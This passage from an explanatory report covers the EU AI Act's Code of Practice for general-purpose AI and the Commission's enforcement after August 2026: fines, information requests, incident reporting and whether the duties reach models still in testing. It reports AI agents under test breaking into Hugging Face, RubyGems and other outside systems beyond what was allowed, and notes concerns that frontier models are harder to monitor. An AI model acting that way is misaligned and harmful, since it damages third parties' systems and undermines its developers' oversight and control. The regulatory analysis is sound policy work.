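So the law firms' phrase is wrong. In a dispute, a signatory can present its adherence to the Code as evidence, but the Commission does not have to presume that the company complies. A signature alone is weaker evidence, since it only signals that the company intends to follow the Code.

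Article 55(2) requires "alternative adequate means" of compliance from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, but it is unclear whether the Code of Practice counts as approved. The 2024 text of Article 56, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, let the European Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU. The Commission's August 2025 confirmation that the Code is adequate was only an opinion. This has probably not hurt signatories in practice, because the Commission treats the finding of adequacy as enough for them to rely on the Code.

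A provider that doesn't sign the Code must explain in more detail how it complies with the Act. Suppose two companies, one of which has signed the Code, test their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The signatory can show the AI Office that it followed the Code's measures on evaluation. The other company must describe its own tests and explain why they satisfy Article 55. The Commission suggests that it do this with a "gap analysis", comparing its measures with those in the Code. Meta's measures could therefore still be compared with the Code's, even though it refused to sign. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, while for signatories it will focus on whether they keep their commitments.

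Signatories also got some leeway at the start, because the Commission recognised that they needed time to implement a newly published Code, especially its cybersecurity measures. If a signatory did not implement everything at once, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a broken commitment, and would assume good faith and help the company. The Commission gave up little by doing this, because it could not fine any model provider before August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, described supervision up to that point as "very cooperative".

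Commitments made under a code of practice can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account but doesn't specify a discount. A signatory that made a serious effort to follow the Code can presumably hope for a lower fine, but one that ignored it would have a much weaker case.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories can also discuss with the AI Office what the Code means in practice. The Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026 and includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (2026). Most signatories have joined, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (2026). Members can comment on draft guidance, and the Office has promised to publish summaries of the meetings. The Taskforce is required to meet only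 once a year, but it had held four meetings by 17 July 2026.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a discussion of "marginal-risk" clauses. Such a clause in a company's safety framework allows it to advance a model's capabilities because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The argument is that holding back does little good if a similar danger already exists. But if several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their limits. The AI Office told signatories to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, which leaves much room for disagreement about what is exceptional.

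At the same meeting, the Office reminded companies that rightsholders must be able to find out which web crawlers a company uses and whether those crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that states what crawlers may copy from a website. Three weeks later, some companies' training summaries still left out the crawlers' names.

### Too strict or too weak?

Industry criticised the Code well before it was final. Nover's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* reports that in February 2025 Kaplan said the draft imposed "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", and Google's Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction". By the summer Google had decided to sign. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and Code still risked slowing AI in Europe. Google was worried about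 departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

The Code states that it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones", which answers the charge of overreach; the law firm Paul, Weiss quotes this passage in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the Act, defended the Code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

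Meta is right that the Code includes details that aren't in the Act, such as a 14-day limit for answering other companies' questions and a list of four risk responsibilities. But a rule as broad as "assess and mitigate" needs some detail before anyone can check compliance, and a company that dislikes the Code's version can propose another. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty has held up somewhat better. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code came out, the Commission was still publishing a legal analysis of how to interpret one of the Code's commitments.

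Other critics think the Code requires too little. In July 2025, a coalition of organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and other rightsholders said that the Code, the guidelines and the template for training summaries failed to address their main concerns. Civil-society groups focus more on verification. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected in an open letter of November 2026 that the most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results, and to enforce the Act and the Code in full.

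This seems the more serious criticism, because the safety chapter depends so heavily on companies' judgments about their own models. Just before enforcement began, for example, OpenAI published an account of how its practices line up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such accounts are useful, but outsiders can't check most of their contents. The AI Office can ask for the evidence, and the value of signing depends partly on how often it does.

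Tightening the Code's text would be harder, because signatories have to sign any updated version afresh, and a company that finds the new commitments too demanding can decline. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

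## How has the Commission used its enforcement powers since August 2026?

The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal questions about three weeks later. By early December it had sent more questions, including two rounds to OpenAI and Anthropic, but had announced no formal case, order or fine against any model provider.

### What the Commission can do

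| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and answers | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | Earlier answers were insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
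| 101 | Fine the provider | The breach was intentional or negligent |

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer. The company's lawyers can reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer is itself grounds for a fine. The Commission would probably give a warning first. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores one request can receive another, and risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

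Under Article 92, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, through the model's programming interface or by other means.

Requests under Article 93 ("Power to request measures") work like orders, because a provider that refuses risks a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers during those talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

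Under Article 93, the Commission can require measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models. It can require a company to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, though a recall without testing would be hard to defend in court. The Commission can also fine a breach of Article 55 without an evaluation. But if it wants a company to make a model safer and keep it on the market, it needs either the company's cooperation or the ability to test the model.

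The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €30 billion risks a fine of up to €900 million. For smaller providers the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a provider with €100 million. Article 99 sets a lower maximum for national fines on small companies, but Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines, does not. In theory, a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined more than its annual revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

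Before it fines a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A recital reproduced by Springlex also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market-surveillance law, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts.

### Where the AI Office gets its information

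The AI Office opened three reporting channels when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can report the model's provider through a second channel. Anyone can use the third, a complaint tool, but only for complaints about providers of the AI systems that the Office supervises. The three therefore include no dedicated channel for, say, a novelist who objects to a model's training summary.

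The Office also appointed Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser. Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, supports the Office's work on testing and evaluating models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before enforcement began.

### From the first requests to a possible formal case

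The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. Under EU competition law, a company can leave a request with this label unanswered without being fined, which fits Euractiv's account of a second, more serious request.

The requests had two strands. The safety and security strand covered three matters, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv:

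- how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright and transparency strand went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports more than 30 recipients in total, while Euractiv reports more than 30 for the copyright requests alone. The copyright requests may have led companies to publish more training summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's count of public summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December, although the increase began before the requests went out.

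During 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing got into the systems of outside organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the testing does not appear to have been a formal evaluation under Article 92.

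On 9 October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

In November, the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk recounts.

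On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

OpenAI and Anthropic seem more likely to have received their first formal requests in October than in August, though sources differ. Stanciuc dates the requests to October. Virkkunen had said in August that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them, and by mid-September the Commission had not said whether these two had received a request. It was in close contact with both companies in September and apparently turned to formal requests when their voluntary answers fell short.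 However, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which could mean that both companies were among the August recipients.

### Which incidents did OpenAI report?

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers made that incident public in September. The spokesperson said the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI.

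It is less clear that OpenAI had to report it. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Act required the missing report, but Euractiv points out that the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to gather public information. But the registry's operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

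The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A four-day freeze at a software registry might not qualify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

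Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, which involved a German-language wiki. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that it had not. Cornelißen's account is probably right, since it relies on the Commission's confirmation, but the report may have been late. Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the Act required a report.

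A provider that is unsure whether to report has fairly little to lose by doing so. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act and does not want to ban research, told Soares that the EU should deter irresponsible companies with clearer rules and large enough fines for breaking them. A clearer threshold for reporting incidents would be a good place to start, because each company now decides for itself which ones are serious enough to report.

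### Do the duties apply to models still in testing?

Several lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. They say the Act is product law, so its duties begin when a company places a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also calls it product legislation, but he told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model's release.

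The Commission holds that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the company retires the model. Its guidelines define the lifecycle the same way.

The binding text mostly supports the lawyers' position where a company never releases the model. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release from the Act. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception, but an accidental escape doesn't fit it well, even if the model reached real organisations. Article 3 defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act.

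Two other definitions in Article 3 support the same conclusion. The definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, support both sides. Recital 25 confirms that the exclusion covers product-oriented research and testing, but a company must still comply once it releases the result. Recital 114, however, calls for evaluations of a model, "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and for measures along its entire lifecycle. Recital 115 says a provider should report a serious incident that "the development or use of the model" causes. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot override an article.

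The Commission's best argument from the articles probably rests on Article 52. Its two-week deadline for notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model can expire before training has finished, so at least one duty applies to unreleased models. The lawyers could reply that this is a single, specific exception, and that legislators would have said so in the Act if they had meant to regulate all testing of unreleased models.

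A reasonable reading is that the Commission can examine how a company developed and tested a model that it later places on the market, but has a weak case if the company never releases the model. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident as the company's flagship. If OpenAI had already released that model in the EU, Article 2(8) would not cover the test, because the exclusion ends with release. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that even academics who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub may lose this exclusion and have to comply with the Act.

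The companies have another possible defence. The incidents that the Commission is asking about took place before 2 August 2026, the date it gained the power to fine model providers. The duties already applied, but it is uncertain whether the Commission can fine a company for a breach that ended before that date. It could more easily punish a company that is still failing to assess risks or still hasn't filed a required report.

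Gori also asks whether a company can defend itself by saying that it did not want the incident to happen. Article 101 mostly settles this for fines, because negligence is enough. The Commission would therefore have to examine what the company did to prevent an escape.

The Commission can still ask questions, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market and how they contain models during tests is relevant to whether their risk management is adequate. The dispute becomes decisive only if the Commission tries to impose a measure or a fine. Withdrawing an unreleased model from the market would achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab sees a similar problem with released models, because a provider can say that it has fixed the fault or switched to another model. He wants regulators to clarify what mitigation they could demand instead, which might include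 restricting a model's internet access until the company solves the safety problem.

### Does the Commission have what it needs?

In September, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was responding to a journalist's question about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of frontier AI.

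Critics mostly accept that the Commission has the legal powers but worry that it won't use them. In July, researchers and civil-society groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", according to Tech Policy Press. After the first requests, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote on LinkedIn that the Commission could not enforce the Act through such requests alone, according to Soares. In their November open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain call for the EU to verify companies' claims. According to Uuk, they urge the leaders to ensure that the Commission's requests are followed by evaluations and, where necessary, removal from the market and fines.

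Benifei told Soares that the Commission must give the AI Office "the political backing, resources, and technical expertise to act immediately". The office does seem short of resources. Thirty-six people is a small unit for testing the most advanced models of several large companies, even with outside experts, and the Commission can't require a company to mitigate a systemic risk until someone has done that testing. Sending questions takes much less work, but the companies themselves supply the answers.

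The Commission may find it harder to secure political backing because the two companies closest to a formal case are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests. He said the administration had reacted that way to the Commission's enforcement of its digital-markets rules, including its attempt to fine Google.
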